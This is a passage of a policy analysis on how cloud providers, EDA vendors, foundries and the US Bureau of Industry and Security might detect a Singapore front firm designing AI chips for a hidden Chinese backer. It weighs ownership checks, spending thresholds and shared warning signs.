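The provider would learn very little from identity checks. Whether the firm belongs to an innocent family or a Chinese company, it would pass because it has a real registration, a real director and a working bank account. To learn anything useful, the provider would have to ask about beneficial owners. The family could then disclose its ownership in confidence. The Chinese company could split its stake or pay someone in Singapore to pose as the owner, but either would be riskier for it than saying nothing.

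The spending level at which customers must declare a purpose makes a large difference. Suppose the firm uses an average of 2,000 cores over a year at the same five cents per core-hour, for a bill of $876,000. A $1 million threshold would miss it. A $500,000 threshold would catch it, unless the firm split its work equally between two providers and paid each $438,000.

A firm above the threshold has to describe its project. An honest firm would probably say it is designing an accelerator, since that's legal. A deceptive firm could say the same but name an invented customer in Europe, or it could call the chip a network switch. The provider could seldom disprove either story from its usage records. If 20,000 customers were above the threshold and each declaration took two hours to check, the provider would need about 24 people working full-time for a year. Nearly all the declarations would come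 from customers who had never designed a chip.

Sharing warning signs has more potential, because each company sees a different part of the project. The cloud provider might see logins from Shenzhen, the vendor might get a support request that mentions high-bandwidth memory, and the foundry might receive an order for what the firm calls a camera chip. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but together they make it hard to believe that the chip is for a camera.

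Checking for several warning signs together could make suspicions more reliable. As a rough example, suppose one firm has a hidden Chinese backer for every 50 similar firms that don't, and each of three warning signs is five times as common among firms with such a backer. A firm that shows one sign then has odds of 5 to 50 of having a hidden Chinese backer, or about a 9 percent chance. If the signs are independent, a firm that shows all three has odds of 125 to 50, or about a 71 percent chance.

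The signs would not be fully independent. An innocent firm that hired a subcontractor in Shenzhen to design its memory interface could show two of them. The companies would also need permission to share what they know. Their contracts protect customers' information, login records can be personal data, and a foundry might not want a cloud provider that designs its own chips to learn about a rival's order. They could instead report separately to a government office that compared the reports. In the United States, the obvious choice would be BIS, if it had enough staff and working databases. The Chinese backer could still use one company to rent machines, another to hold the licenses and a third to order the chip, so that each report named a different company.

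The foundry rule already covers much of this case. Under the criteria Holland & Knight describes, a Singapore firm apparently can't count as an authorized designer, so it has to apply for approval and disclose its owners to BIS, or the foundry has to get a license. WilmerHale notes that a separate license requirement applies to finished chips going to Singapore unless the recipient is, or ultimately belongs to, a company headquartered in the United States.

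The innocent firm must wait months, and its backers must give up their privacy, at least toward the US government. The Chinese backer might try to hide behind a contract design house in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has made compliance easier for designers there by postponing the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval from April 13, 2026 until at least the end of the year. Whether hiding this way works depends on whom the foundry treats as the designer. A rule requiring design houses to name their clients' beneficial owners would close this gap more directly than a new duty on every cloud provider.

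If TSMC refuses the order and the firm turns to SMIC, the foundry duty no longer helps, and the EDA vendor becomes the best remaining checkpoint. There are only three main vendors, so checking ownership at each sale or renewal would involve far fewer companies than checking everyone who rents servers. A vendor's salespeople may prefer not to ask about ownership, as Cadence's case shows, so BIS would have to inspect the records and punish vendors that ignored obvious signs.

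The cloud provider's records become important if the vendor accepts a false claim about who owns the firm, or if the firm uses a pirated design tool. If the provider had to keep verified customer and login records, an investigator could find out who had been working in the Singapore firm's account, and the provider would not have to guess in advance what the chip was for.
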